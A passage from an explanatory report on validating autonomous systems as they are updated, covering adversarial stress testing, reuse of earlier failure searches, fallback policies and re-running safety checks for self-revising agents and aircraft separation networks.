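where $p(x|s)$ is the natural probability of disturbance $x$, $E$ is the set of failure states, and $\lambda$ is a small positive constant. The adversary gains 1 for causing a failure and loses a little for each unlikely disturbance, so it looks for the most likely route to an accident. In the driving test, the pedestrian had a 96% chance of walking steadily and a 1% chance of accelerating in each of four directions. A sudden acceleration cost the adversary $4.6\lambda$, compared with $0.04\lambda$ for a steady step. In air traffic, the disturbances could be gusts of wind or slow responses from pilots.

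When the system changes, the adversary can reuse what it learned from earlier versions. It estimates the value of each disturbance by combining the earlier estimates $Q_i$ with a new one learned from scratch:

$$Q(s) = w_0(s)\,Q_{\text{new}}(s) + \sum_i w_i(s)\,Q_i(s)$$

The weights sum to 1 and depend on the state, so the search can use an old estimate in states where the system still fails in the same way and ignore it in others.

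Corso and Kochenderfer tested this on ten versions of a gridworld agent, each better than the last, and on ten versions of a simulated car whose blind spot shrank from 30 to 6 degrees. Reusing the old searches reduced the training needed by up to half in the gridworld, and more than tenfold for some versions of the car. Fine-tuning only the last layer of the previous search network gave a good start but often ended up finding failures less effectively than a search from scratch. This is dangerous in a safety test because a weak search makes the new policy look safer than it is.

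Reuse also helped less when the systems failed in very different ways. In such cases in the gridworld, the basic method took longer than starting from scratch, though adding learned adjustments to the old estimates cut training by up to half. These searches find failures but do not measure how often they occur in normal operation, so developers still need the frozen test.

In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026), a robot tests each updated policy for a fixed number of trials, with the old policy as a fallback. The system can reject the update early but can adopt it only at the end, so a lucky streak cannot end the test early. It also checks that the update has not lost skills that earlier updates added. Falling back to the old policy lets a robot retry a failed grasp, but it cannot undo a loss of separation between aircraft, so an aircraft policy would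 need to pass such a test in simulation first.

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) measured the value of repeating safety checks for software agents that revise their own programs. Requirements changed partway through each of 72 test histories, and in 22 of them the program then in use was unsafe under the new requirements. Checking programs again before deployment prevented all 22 unsafe outcomes but required 23.1% more validation tests. The original program remained safe in all 72 histories and would have made a good fallback, but a transferred policy usually has no safe original to fall back on.

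Developers need to record which version of each component every test covered so that they know which tests to repeat. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends marking a test result as out of date whenever a component it depends on changes. It also recommends rerunning old tests after hardware changes, because average performance can improve even when the new version fails in cases that the previous version handled correctly. These recommendations come from a review of past failures, and nobody has yet tested them over several generations of a self-improving robot.

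The target environment can change as well. ICAO requires periodic safety reviews for operations with reduced separation to continue. A separation network would need similar reviews, because a new route through its sector could outdate its test results even if its weights had not changed.
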